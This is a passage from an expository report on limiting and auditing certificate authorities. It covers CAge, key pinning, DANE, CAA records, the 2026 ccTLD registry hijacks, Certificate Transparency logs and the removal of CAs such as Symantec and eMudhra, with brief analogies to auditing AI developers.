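The rules also had to keep working as CAs found new customers. Kasten and colleagues tested the basic rule on a second scan, made six months after the first. It accepted 99.84% of new certificates and rejected the other 1,506, which were mostly in small or unpopular TLDs. A browser maker could check that many by hand, at about eight a day, although each would have caused a false warning for a website's visitors. The 99.84% figure applies only to the basic rule, which gave the 75% reduction. For the reduction of nearly 90%, Kasten and colleagues report only that the rules would not hinder 99% of CA activity.

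The formula probably overstates CAge's benefit, because it counts every CA equally while an attacker can choose a CA that suits the target. For someone who wants to impersonate a particular .com site, the basic rule eliminates 787 CAs and leaves 420. Suppose again that each CA has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious break-in during a year, and that break-ins are independent. The chance of a break-in at one or more of the CAs with power over this site then falls from about 70% to about 34%, a reduction of about half rather than 75%. The risk for a .uk site would fall further, to about 12%, because fewer than 11% of CAs had signed in .uk.

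### DigiNotar and Comodo under CAge

In data collected a year before the DigiNotar break-in, the DigiNotar intermediate that later signed the rogue Google certificate had not signed any certificates for .com domains. With CAge in place, people in Iran would have seen a warning. Kasten and colleagues conclude that CAge would have prevented the attack, but that assumes users would have heeded the warning.

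CAge would not have stopped the Comodo attack. The Comodo intermediate that signed the fraudulent certificates had already signed more than 25,000 others in .com, so a few more would have looked normal. Fraudulent certificates from large CAs would generally have looked normal too, because 18 of the 20 largest had signed in more than 100 TLDs.

eMudhra's weak keys would have been an easy case. Its eight intermediates appeared in no public record of issued certificates, so the basic rule would have given them no scope whatsoever. (The paper would let a new CA declare its intended scope in advance, and a broad declaration by eMudhra would have undone this.) However, the command-line tools and other software that the weak keys exposed most would have needed CAge just as much as browsers did.

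Inferred limits therefore work best on CAs that serve few sites. They do little to constrain the few CAs that serve most of the web, which browser makers would also find hardest to remove.

### Widening an inferred limit

An attacker could also manipulate the record from which CAge infers its rules. Suppose the attacker has broken into a CA that has never signed a certificate for a .com domain. The attacker registers an ordinary .com domain and buys a certificate for it from this CA. The certificate is accurate, but if the browser maker updates its rules automatically, the next scan adds .com to the CA's scope, and the attacker can then forge a certificate for any .com site. With a threshold of 25, the attacker would need 26 domains, which cost perhaps a few hundred dollars.

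Kasten and colleagues therefore wanted browser makers to put each exception on a watchlist, vet it by hand and approve only that one domain. They thought CAs that don't sign for the public would remain safe without this precaution. That seems doubtful, because an intruder who controls a CA's signing server can sign a certificate for the intruder's own domain without buying one.

No major browser adopted CAge.

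### Key pinning

The formula reaches its minimum when browsers trust exactly one CA for each domain. Kasten and colleagues rejected this option because browser makers would need an enormous list, would have to update it constantly, and would raise an impractical number of false alarms when sites changed CAs. But a site's owner knows which CAs or keys the site will use. In key pinning, the owner names the acceptable keys, and the browser refuses any certificate chain that contains none of them.

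Chrome's built-in list of pins for Google's sites exposed DigiNotar's forged certificate, but such a list can't cover the whole web. HTTP Public Key Pinning, a 2015 standard, let any site send its own pins to the browser with an expiry time. The browser remembered the pins and enforced them on later visits. This constrained even a compromised CA, at least for users who had visited the genuine site before.

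It also created a new way for site owners to lock visitors out by mistake. If an owner lost the pinned keys, returning visitors' browsers refused to connect until the pins expired. The owner couldn't send new pins, because the browser would reject the connection before receiving them. An attacker who controlled a domain for even an hour could cause the same lockout by pinning visitors to the attacker's key, then demand a ransom from the owner. Few sites took the risk, and Chrome dropped the feature in 2019 and Firefox in 2020.

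Pinning reduced weakest-link failure but created an acute form of dependence failure. If a site had pinned only eMudhra's keys, for example, its returning visitors would have lost access when browsers stopped accepting eMudhra.

### DANE

Another approach uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. With DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities (DANE), a site's owner publishes a DNS record that specifies which key or CA a client should accept for the site. The client enforces this restriction, so a compromised CA can't bypass it.

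An attacker could still forge the DNS record, so DANE requires DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)*, by Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues (2024), notes that DNSSEC is not widely deployed. Major browsers never adopted DANE.

DANE is still attractive because the structure of the DNS limits which domains each authority can vouch for, so nobody has to infer those limits from a scan or write them into a browser. In DNSSEC, the operators of the DNS root vouch for each TLD's keys, and the registry, the organisation that runs a TLD, vouches for the keys of the domains below it. The .nl registry can vouch for a Dutch bank's .nl domain but not for google.com. However, DANE also makes site owners more dependent on the registry. An owner who loses confidence in a CA can switch to another the same day, but leaving a registry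 means changing the site's name.

### CAA records

Today, domain owners can most easily limit which CAs may issue certificates for their domain by publishing a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, a DNS entry that names the permitted CAs. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, has required CAs to check these records since 2017.

Before it issues a certificate for www.example.com, a CA looks for a CAA record at that name. If it finds none, it tries example.com and then com, and stops at the first name that has a record. If the record names the CA, or if there is no record anywhere, the CA may issue. Browsers don't check CAA records, so a certificate that violates one works as well as any other.

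A hijacked CA can therefore ignore CAA. DigiNotar's intruder operated the signing servers directly and would have skipped the check. Anyone who computed eMudhra's private keys could have signed certificates on their own computer without checking CAA.

CAA could have helped at Comodo, where CAge would have failed. Comodo's signing systems were still working as designed, so they would have refused the orders if they had checked CAA records and the targeted companies had named other CAs in theirs. CAA works against people who deceive a CA, provided the CA itself remains honest and competent. If AI developers published lists of their approved auditors and only the auditors checked them, those lists would also depend on the auditors' honesty and competence.

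Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues studied how well honest CAs and domain owners handle CAA. They collected 4.6 million different certificates from the public certificate logs over two weeks in June 2024. They looked up the CAA records for every domain name as soon as possible after its certificate appeared, and compared the records with the CA that had issued the certificate.

The names in CAA records are ambiguous because CAs choose their own identifiers, and several CAs can share one. At least 21 CAs, including eMudhra, accepted sectigo.com because they used Sectigo's infrastructure. A site owner who listed only sectigo.com therefore authorised eMudhra too, probably without knowing it. The German bank DKB has its own CA, which DigiCert runs, but that CA has no identifier of its own. The bank has to name digicert.com, which also authorises DigiCert's other subsidiaries.

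Inheritance also caused problems, because the search for a CAA record moves up through parent domains and can reach one that someone else controls. More than 777,000 domain names in the study were subject to a CAA policy set in a separate DNS zone, a part of the DNS with its own administration. CAA records can also contain an email address at which a CA may confirm ownership. For 108 domains, the address came from a parent in another zone, so the parent could have obtained a certificate for a domain it did not control.

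Some owners made typing errors. The owners of two domains tried to restrict issuance to Let's Encrypt but wrote the tag "isssue" instead of "issue". CAs ignore tags they don't recognise, so these records allowed every CA to issue certificates. Another 1,319 domains had the same garbled Let's Encrypt entry, and most of these had an identical list of CAs, which suggests that their owners had copied it.

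The study also found two faults at GoDaddy, a large CA. GoDaddy's software read the CA identifier in the tag for wildcard certificates but not in the tag for ordinary ones, so GoDaddy treated itself as authorised when it was not. The software also accepted any identifier that matched a pattern, when it should have required an exact domain name. GoDaddy confirmed both faults, and the second had led to misissued certificates.

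Outsiders needed considerable effort to find these faults, and often they could not prove them. Ordinary DNS records are unsigned and undated, and a CA may rely on a CAA record that is up to eight hours old. By the time a certificate appears in a public log, the owner may have changed the record. Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues suspect that this explains most of the mismatches they found. They call CAA a "toothless security scheme" because neither the site's owner nor its users can check whether a CA obeyed it. That is a little harsh, considering what CAA could have done at Comodo, but they are right that outsiders mostly have to take a CA's word that it complied.

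### The hijacks of .gh, .sl and .as

In September 2026 attackers exploited every CA's reliance on the DNS. A CA has to establish that an applicant controls a domain. As Google explains, it typically gives the applicant a random value to publish in a specified place, such as a DNS record, and then looks for it there. This works only if the DNS returns correct answers.

Attackers compromised the registries of .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), they altered authoritative DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for those of other organisations. Google's systems were intact, and Google had no reason to believe that the certificate authorities had done anything wrong.

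The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) found 12 certificates in the public logs for Google and YouTube domains, including google.com.gh and google.sl. Let's Encrypt issued 11 and ZeroSSL issued one. They first appeared in the logs on 22 September for .gh, 25 September for .sl and 27 September for .as. ZeroSSL revoked its certificate about 34 hours after it appeared, but Let's Encrypt left five of its certificates unrevoked for more than six days.

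CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports a higher total of 32, which the news site iTnews reached by comparing the logs with Chrome's blocklist. Nobody had independently reproduced this count. Most of the certificates in each hijack were issued within about 90 minutes, so the attackers had evidently prepared their requests.

Something similar had happened to Togo's registry in 2017. In *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*, a Mozilla forum discussion that Cater (2017) started, Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson concluded that attackers had controlled the .tg registry from about 25 October to 10 November. A Comodo representative reported that the company had been rejecting applications for names under gouv.tg, the Togolese government's domain, and then suddenly issued certificates covering around 170 of them. He acknowledged that the government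 might have been setting up a lot of websites. Let's Encrypt refused to issue certificates in .tg for two weeks, until the registry's operator confirmed the break-in and said it had fixed the problem. A CA can evidently limit its own scope when it doubts a registry, but only after somebody notices the attack.

Registry hijacks also show the value of limiting each authority to its own domains. Attackers with full control of .gh could threaten every site in .gh but none in .com, .de or .tg, whereas the compromise of DigiNotar exposed every domain.

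### What a CAA record can do under a hijacked registry

Suppose that Google has published a CAA record for google.com.gh that authorises only its own CA, and that an attacker controls the .gh registry.

1. The registry holds the entry that says which name servers answer for google.com.gh. The attacker changes it to point to the attacker's own server.
2. The attacker asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, and the attacker publishes it on this server.
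3. Let's Encrypt finds the value where it should be and concludes that the applicant controls the domain.
4. Let's Encrypt looks for a CAA record. Google's record is still on Google's name server, but the registry now sends the query to the attacker's server, which returns no record, or one that authorises Let's Encrypt.
5. Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, having followed every rule.

CAs now carry out these checks from several places on the internet. Google describes this as a defence against attackers who reroute a CA's traffic, since an attacker who can reroute traffic from one location may not be able to do so from the others. It doesn't help when the registry returns a false answer, because every location gets the same one. DNSSEC might not help either, because the registry vouches for the keys of the domains below it, and an attacker with enough control over the registry could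 substitute a key.

Cater, discussing the Togo case, mentioned a possible exception if the CA still had a stored copy of the genuine CAA record. But a CA that had never done business with Google would have had no reason to look up that record in the previous few hours.

So CAA offers almost no protection during the hijack, but it becomes useful afterwards. Under the rules in force since March 2026, a CA that has confirmed an applicant's control of a domain may rely on that check for later certificates for up to 200 days. The attacker's account at the CA may therefore still count as validated after the owner has recovered the domain, and the attacker could order new certificates without controlling it. However, the CA must look up CAA records again before it issues a certificate. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, for this reason,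 Google advises restoring a restrictive CAA record after a hijack.

In the example, Google's restored record would exclude Let's Encrypt, so the attacker could get no more certificates from that CA. But if a domain's owner uses Let's Encrypt, a record that names it also authorises the attacker's account there. Google therefore also recommends account binding, in which the CAA record names both the CA and the owner's account at it.

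CAA does not affect certificates the attacker has already obtained. The owner has to find them in the public logs and ask the CA to revoke them.

Browsers could have stopped the attack itself by limiting which CAs may vouch for each domain. In the records that The Hacker News reviewed, every certificate for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as except the forgeries came from Google's own CA, so a browser that had pinned these domains to that CA would have refused every forgery. CAge's rules for whole TLDs would probably have allowed the forgeries, since Let's Encrypt serves sites in so many countries.

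### Limits in force in 2026

| Limit | Who sets it | Who enforces it | Does it bind a compromised CA? | Does it stop a registry hijacker? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name constraints | The CA above | Client software | Yes, outside the permitted domains | No, if the CA may sign in that TLD | Optional |
| Limits on particular CAs | Browser maker | Browser | Yes, outside the permitted domains | No, if the CA may sign in that TLD | Available as a sanction |
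| CAge | Browser maker, from scans | Browser | Only if the CA has signed in few TLDs | Rarely | Never adopted by a major browser |
| Web-wide key pinning | Site owner | Browser | Yes, for returning visitors | Yes, for returning visitors | Gone from Chrome and Firefox |
| Built-in pins | Browser maker, with the site owner | Browser | Yes | Yes | A small number of sites |
| DANE | Domain owner | Client software | Yes | No | Not in major browsers |
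| CAA | Domain owner | The CA | No | Only after the hijack | Mandatory for CAs to check, optional for owners |

For most websites, the only limit of their own choosing is therefore CAA, which a compromised CA can ignore.

The rules are, however, shortening the time an attacker has to exploit an old validation. Nameshield's *It's official* reports that from 15 March 2029, the last step in the current schedule, CAs may reuse a domain validation for at most ten days, and certificates will last no more than 47 days. Sites will then have to renew far more often, so they will notice sooner if their CA stops working.

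CAA can also make a site dependent on one CA. In the 2024 study, about 90% of the CAA policies for ordinary certificates named Let's Encrypt, and about 38% named only Let's Encrypt. When Let's Encrypt stopped issuing for a few hours in May 2026, a site with one of those single-CA policies could not have gotten a certificate elsewhere until its owner edited the record. But editing the record is easy, and unlike a pin, a CAA record doesn't leave an instruction in visitors' browsers that the owner can't withdraw.

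## Public logs of certificates

Domain owners can't stop every CA from signing certificates for their domains, but they can find out when one has by checking the public logs of certificates in Certificate Transparency (CT). Anyone can read a log, and its operator may add entries but never remove them. Google proposed CT in 2012, the year after the DigiNotar break-in, and Chrome was enforcing it by 2018, according to Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*. DigiNotar could not list everything its own servers had signed, so it helps that other organisations keep the CT logs.

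### From the CA to the log and back

Suppose that a bank orders a new certificate.

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same domain name, public key and dates as the final certificate but carries a mark that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a dated and signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time. Older logs may take up to a day. For logs of a newer design, Chrome allows at most one minute.
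4. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the bank.
5. When a customer visits the bank's site, the browser checks the SCTs against its list of recognised logs. If there are too few, it refuses to connect normally.
6. Monitors, which are programs that read every new log entry, look for the bank's domain and alert the bank.

The CA collects the logs' promises to publish a certificate before it has a working certificate. An attacker who wants to fool a browser that requires Certificate Transparency (CT) therefore has to disclose the forgery to the logs first.

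The SCT dates also provide a check on the CA itself, because log operators supply them, whereas the CA can write any start date into a certificate. When the Chrome Root Program phased out eMudhra's remaining root, it used each certificate's earliest SCT to decide whether the certificate was too new to accept.

### A log with four entries

These promises would mean little if an operator could secretly delete an entry. The logs make deletions detectable with a Merkle tree, which combines many fingerprints into one. Each fingerprint is a short string, typically 32 bytes, that a hash function, *H*, computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string.

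Take a log that contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator calculates:

- a fingerprint for each certificate: *a* = *H*(A), *b* = *H*(B), *c* = *H*(C), *d* = *H*(D)
- a fingerprint for each pair: *ab* = *H*(*a*, *b*), *cd* = *H*(*c*, *d*)
- a fingerprint for the whole log, called the root: *H*(*ab*, *cd*)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. If anyone alters B, then *b* changes, so *ab* changes, and so does the root.

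Suppose a monitor last visited when the log contained only A and B, and saved the root, which was then *ab*. When the monitor returns, the operator sends it *cd* and the new root. The monitor calculates *H*(*ab*, *cd*) using its saved copy of *ab*. If the result matches the new root, A and B are still in the log, unchanged and in the same order. To remove B without failing this test, the operator would have to find different entries that also produce *ab*, which is infeasible.

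A similar calculation can confirm that a particular certificate is in the log. Someone who has C needs only *d* and *ab* to work out the root. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to this proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 fingerprints, less than a kilobyte in total.

A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, one with a forged certificate and one without, and show the bank's monitor only the second. Both trees would pass the tests above. People can detect the trick only by comparing the roots they have each received. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* provides for this kind of checking. Google tests that a log is "append-only and consistent from every point of view" before Chrome recognises it, and keeps querying the log afterwards.

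### Two logs, two operators

In 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. In both cases, at least two operators must run the logs. Firefox requires the same numbers, according to Ben Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (2025), and recognises the logs on Google's list. The three-log rule now affects few new certificates, because they may last at most 200 days, and it will affect none once the limit falls to 100 days in 2027.

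The operators must differ because an SCT is only a signature, and an operator could sign one without publishing the certificate. Hardenize, a company that checks websites' security settings, pointed out that a CA and two log operators could collude to produce a certificate that browsers accept and nobody else can see. If the CA ran one of the logs, it would need only one accomplice. Even different operators may not be fully independent. Hardenize also noted that a government could compel several operators in the same country, and that most logs ran the same software, so one flaw could compromise several of them.

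Google used to require at least one SCT from one of its own logs. Ristić (2022) reported in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* that Chrome would drop this rule in April 2022. By then Chrome had introduced SCT auditing, which checks a sample of the SCTs that browsers receive to see whether the certificates are in the logs.

Log operators can fail too. In May 2020 Apple retired a log run by DigiCert, a large CA, after DigiCert announced that someone might have compromised the log's signing key. A thief with this key could have signed and backdated promises (SCTs) for certificates that never appeared in the log, but would still have needed an SCT from another operator. Chrome's policy also requires at least one SCT from a log that Chrome has not retired.

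Retiring a log is much less disruptive than removing a CA, because another operator has also promised to log each certificate. By requiring two such promises, browsers also reduce the harm from a dishonest log. However, a CA can't issue a certificate Chrome will accept unless logs from two operators are working.

### Who can recognise a false certificate

Log operators don't check whether the bank asked for the certificate. They add a forged one exactly as they add a genuine one, so CT does not prevent misissuance. It works because the bank knows what it has ordered. (The developer named in an overly lenient AI audit report may be quite happy to see it in a public log.)

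Cloudflare has automated this kind of recognition for the certificates it manages on its customers' behalf. According to Yang and Nakarikanti's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Cloudflare generates a new key pair for each certificate and records a fingerprint of the public key before ordering the certificate. When a certificate for the customer's domain appears in a log, the monitor checks its key against the recorded fingerprints and emails the customer if none match. An attacker who copied a recorded public key to avoid the alert couldn't use the certificate, because only Cloudflare has the matching private key.

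The registry hijacks of September 2026 were a good test of whether domain owners can recognize false certificates in the logs. The CAs had followed their rules, so a review of their conduct would have found nothing wrong. But it was obvious to Google that a Let's Encrypt certificate for google.com.gh was false. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* used the logs to reconstruct the attack on Google's domains, domain by domain.

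Google then searched the logs for certificates obtained through the same attacks on other victims, and Chrome blocked those too. At least one came from Cloudflare's own CA, for a domain associated with another large technology company, according to CircleID. Investigators could do this after the hijacks ended because the log entries remained after the false DNS records were gone.

But the logs did not stop the certificates from working until the CAs revoked them, which for some took six days.

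### Browsers and everything else

Anyone who had worked out eMudhra's weak keys could have forged a certificate, but to fool a browser that requires CT, they would have had to submit it to the logs, where it would have stayed. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* reports that the logs have no entries for the compromised intermediates. Helme relays Google's conclusion that Chrome therefore could not have trusted a forged certificate by default.

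Browsers do not always enforce the CT requirement. Administrators can switch it off for their organisation's computers. Chrome also stops enforcing it when its list of logs is 70 days old, because an outdated browser might otherwise reject certificates recorded in newer logs. agwa.name, a blog that covers certificates, reports that Firefox and Edge do the same. *Certificate Transparency*, a page in Mozilla's developer documentation (MDN), says that Firefox for Android has required CT only since version 145, released in November 2025. eMudhra created its weak keys in April 2025, so for about half a year a forger could apparently have got Firefox for Android to accept a certificate that appeared in no log.

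Certificate Transparency (CT) also doesn't cover the two code-signing keys. Zeltser notes that code signing has no equivalent public log, so the lack of log entries is no evidence about whether anyone forged software signatures.

On Macs, Apple's block of 19 October protected Safari, Mail and apps that use Apple's own security software. But according to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs*, it did not protect command-line tools such as curl, git and python3, because they checked certificates against a separate file of trusted CAs.

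*Apple's git still trusts the compromised eMudhra certificates* (2026) let readers try the attack. Programmers use git to download source code, often from GitHub. The page gave a command that directed git to a test server with a forged GitHub certificate, signed by one of the compromised intermediates. If git accepted the certificate, it downloaded a file that began with "INTERCEPTED". A real attacker in the same position could have supplied malicious code or stolen the user's GitHub password.

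That page appeared on 28 October. Two days earlier, Apple had released macOS 27.2, which didn't fix the problem and restored the trusted CAs that some users had removed by hand. Oakley (2026), in *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update*, dates the fix for the three latest versions of macOS to 9 November and for older ones to 20 November. People using macOS 10.14 or earlier had to edit the file themselves. Safari users therefore had protection three weeks before people who used git on the same computer.

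Macs at least get regular updates. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography in the Go programming language, predicted "a very, very long tail" of connected devices, forgotten Linux machines and abandoned tools. Tsai's blog post *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* quotes these remarks, which Valsorda made to Ars Technica.

Maintenance is probably one obstacle to requiring CT in other software. A program needs a current list of logs, because new logs open and old ones retire. Without updates, it would eventually reject good certificates or, like an outdated Chrome, stop checking. Mozilla's removal of the eMudhra root was a cruder way than requiring CT to protect programs that borrow its list of CAs, because some legitimate servers would stop working for users of those programs. Jackson explained that Firefox itself no longer needed the removal.

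### When nobody reads the log

Zeltser writes that CT makes misissuance detectable within minutes, "but only if someone watches". For example, between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Cloudflare had not asked for any of them. Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong addresses. Microsoft's root store trusted Fina, but Apple's, Mozilla's and Chrome's did not.

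All twelve certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare missed every one, even though it operates logs and offers a monitoring service. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company's monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. The company also had not turned on alerts for all its domains, because it had too many certificates to review by hand and too little filtering.

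Outsiders noticed the certificates instead, and somebody posted about them on a public forum on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff mishandled two reports before a message to a CT mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. Within an hour and a half, Cloudflare had asked Fina to revoke the certificates. Microsoft blocked them that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Fina had already revoked the other nine, apparently without telling Cloudflare. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one", because most of the software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't require CT and Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs.

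Ordinary website owners have more reason to stop watching the logs. Cloudflare's alerts are off by default. Before Cloudflare began filtering them, the alerts also covered every routine renewal, which could mean six a year for a single certificate. One customer stopped reading them and later switched them off on all their sites. Cloudflare's monitoring now covers more than 650,000 domains, which is many for one service but a tiny share of the web.

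The best reply to the objection is that one reader can be enough to catch a bad certificate. The outsiders who spotted Fina's certificates did not own the address, and Google found forged certificates for other companies' domains. An attacker also can't know who is reading the logs, so using a forged certificate against a browser risks exposing the compromised CA, which is valuable to the attacker because nobody knows about it.

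This reply works better for famous names than for obscure ones. A stranger can see that a test certificate for Cloudflare's address is suspicious. But a single Let's Encrypt certificate that an attacker obtains for a small clinic's website will look like any other renewal to everyone except the clinic, which has probably never heard of CT. Even Google's monitoring had gaps. The first forged certificates in the registry hijacks dated from 22 September, but Google learned of the hijacks in the week before 6 October. Google now advises owners to monitor all their domains.

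## How certificate authorities are audited and removed

Domain owners can find false certificates in the public logs, but the logs don't show how well a CA guards its keys or trains its staff. Root programs can't inspect every CA themselves, so they require each CA to hire an outside auditor, and they read the auditor's reports. Browsers therefore rely on both the CA and its auditor. If both fail, the root program can remove the CA, but this may harm thousands of websites that did nothing wrong.

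### The annual audit

CAs normally use one of two audit schemes, WebTrust or the standards published by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Accounting firms carry out most WebTrust audits, under criteria that the Canadian accountants' body manages. Accredited inspection bodies check CAs against the ETSI standards.

A typical audit works as follows:

1. The CA publishes a policy document that describes how it checks applicants, protects its keys and fills in its certificates.
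2. The auditor visits the CA, interviews staff, and tests samples of records and controls against the scheme's criteria and the CA's own document.
3. The auditor writes an opinion and lists any failures.
4. The CA publishes the report and files it in a database that the root programs share.
5. The root programs read the report and can demand explanations.

The CA has to repeat the audit every year, with no gap between the periods covered. It chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing the client to a lenient one. The root programs counter this incentive a little by deciding whose reports they will accept.

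An audit also covers only what the auditor looked at on the days they were there. At a CA/Browser Forum (2025) meeting, Clemens Wanko, who represented European auditors, asked how an auditor could get evidence that software for checking domains from several places on the internet kept running as reviewed. A year later SSL.com, a US CA, had to revoke certificates because a vendor's component had not carried out these checks in the prescribed way. According to SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026), the checks had still given the right answers, and there was no sign of a compromise.

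### What the auditors missed

DigiNotar was certified as compliant with an ETSI standard, based on audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers. Fox-IT's investigators then found outdated software, no antivirus protection and a weak administrator password. An ordinary technical test would have exposed these problems. The audits had apparently focused on whether DigiNotar had suitable procedures, and much less on whether a competent intruder could get in.

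In 2016, outsiders documented a long series of faults at WoSign, a Chinese CA. WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an obsolete signature method. It had also bought another CA, StartCom, without telling the root programs. Mozilla concluded that WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, had missed several problems it should have found, and announced that it would no longer accept that office's audits. This was a real penalty, but it applied to only one office of a global firm and came only after WoSign had failed.

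Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, let four partner companies check applicants and order certificates, much as Comodo had. It relied heavily on annual audits of these partners. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the public logs and found certificates for domains whose owners had not requested them. Symantec traced them to a Korean partner, CrossCert, and eventually counted 127 certificates known to be misissued. Google no longer trusted the partners' checks at all, so it also counted certificates that might have been misissued, and put the total at 30,000 or more. Symantec called this figure exaggerated.

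eMudhra's key ceremony of April 2025 should have been easier to check, because the industry's rules have special requirements for creating keys. When a CA makes a root key, an auditor must watch or the CA must film the whole process, and an auditor must report on whether the CA followed its script. The same rule covers an intermediate that one company operates under another company's root. For intermediates under the CA's own root, the rules only recommend a witness or a film. eMudhra's eight keys belonged under its own root, but Sectigo cross-signed all of them within weeks, which on a plain reading made the stricter rule apply.

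It is unclear whether an auditor witnessed the ceremony. A witness might not have helped much, because the script included the faulty rehearsal. The witness could truthfully have reported that staff followed the script.

eMudhra's own assurances were no better a guide. In an earlier incident on Mozilla's records, it had been late to list two intermediates and their cross-signatures in the shared database. It told the root programs that it had generated the keys correctly, in line with "cryptographic and ceremony requirements". These may or may not have been among the eight weak ones. When Sectigo first wrote about the faulty revocation lists in June 2025, its email sat in eMudhra's quarantine folder for three days, according to Mozilla. webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) describes KPMG as an independent reviewer, but once again the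 company under review had picked the reviewer.

These cases probably make audits look worse than they are. If an auditor finds an unlocked server room and the CA fixes the problem, it doesn't make the news. The prospect of an audit may also make a CA keep better records. But no auditor raised the alarm in any of these four cases. The public learned of the failures from a browser user in Iran, participants in a web forum, a researcher reading the logs and another who tested keys. A body that audits AI developers would be wise to pay outsiders for finding problems its own staff have missed.

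### Blocks, cut-off dates and narrower limits

Root programs can block a CA immediately. After the report on eMudhra's weak keys, Google sent Chrome a new blocklist that took effect without an update or restart. This is the right response to a stolen or guessable key, but every legitimate site that depends on the blocked key stops working. No legitimate sites depended on eMudhra's weak keys, but some depended on the root above them. Mozilla's record of the incident links to complaints that two Indian government websites would no longer load, including the one where small businesses register.

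Browser makers hesitated to block DigiNotar because of the disruption it would cause. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar had issued for the government, but it withdrew the exemption within days, when the government lost confidence in those certificates too. Microsoft delayed its block in the Netherlands for a week so that public services could replace their certificates. Dutch users stayed exposed longer because their government depended on DigiNotar.

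Another option is a cut-off date, after which browsers reject new certificates but accept existing ones until they expire. With WoSign, Mozilla had to rely on the dates the CA wrote in its certificates, and threatened to remove WoSign immediately if it backdated any more. Chrome now uses log timestamps instead, as it did with eMudhra. This also protects Chrome's users against most later forgeries, because an intruder who steals the CA's key after the cut-off can't obtain an old timestamp without help from log operators.

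A root program can also keep a CA but limit the domains it can issue certificates for, as Google did when it restricted the French state's CA to French domains. Google treated Symantec more mildly in 2015, after Symantec staff issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. Symantec initially reported 23 test certificates. After Google found more in the logs, Symantec looked again and found another 164 for other organisations' domains and 2,458 for domains that did not exist. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, long before it required this of all CAs.

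### Symantec's nineteen months

When Google lost confidence in Symantec in March 2017, it first proposed restricting the company's certificates gradually, because Symantec was too large to simply block. By Google's account, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the valid certificates on the web in 2015. Under the proposal, Chrome would accept Symantec's certificates for shorter and shorter periods, down to nine months, and would stop displaying the verified company names in them for at least a year.

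After months of public argument, the browser makers and Symantec settled on a different plan:

- From December 2017, another CA would issue Symantec's certificates on its own systems. DigiCert took on this work and bought Symantec's certificate business for about $950 million.
- In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when compulsory logging began.
- In October 2018, it stopped accepting all the rest that came from Symantec's old systems.

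Mozilla had also meant to finish in October, but it postponed the last step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still had certificates that Firefox would have rejected, despite over a year's warning. The process took Chrome about nineteen months, during which its users continued to rely on certificates from systems in which Google had publicly lost confidence.

### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock and Firmaprofesional

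Later removals have been faster, partly because the CAs were smaller.

| CA | Warning | Chrome refuses certificates issued after | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 23 March 2017 | 30 November 2017 | 8 months |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | 4½ months |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 2 months |
| Firmaprofesional | 10 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Under 3 months |
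| eMudhra's remaining root | After 17 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | Under a month |

In March 2024 Entrust, a long-established North American CA, discovered that about 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. It kept issuing them for a time and argued against revoking them quickly, on the grounds that the missing link endangered nobody. Entrust had not lost a key, but Google took the episode, along with years of other incidents and unkept promises, as evidence that Entrust would not follow the rules. Entrust later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

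Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress at both Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google asks whether a CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it. Small CAs do worse on this test than large ones, because an intruder could use either to impersonate any site, but fewer users would miss a small one.

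Chrome's 2025 cut-off was gradual and had exceptions. A certificate that Chunghwa Telecom issued on the last permitted day could remain valid for 398 days, until early September 2026. Companies could also override the restriction on their own computers. Chrome on iPhones was unaffected, because Apple does not allow Google to use its own list of CAs there.

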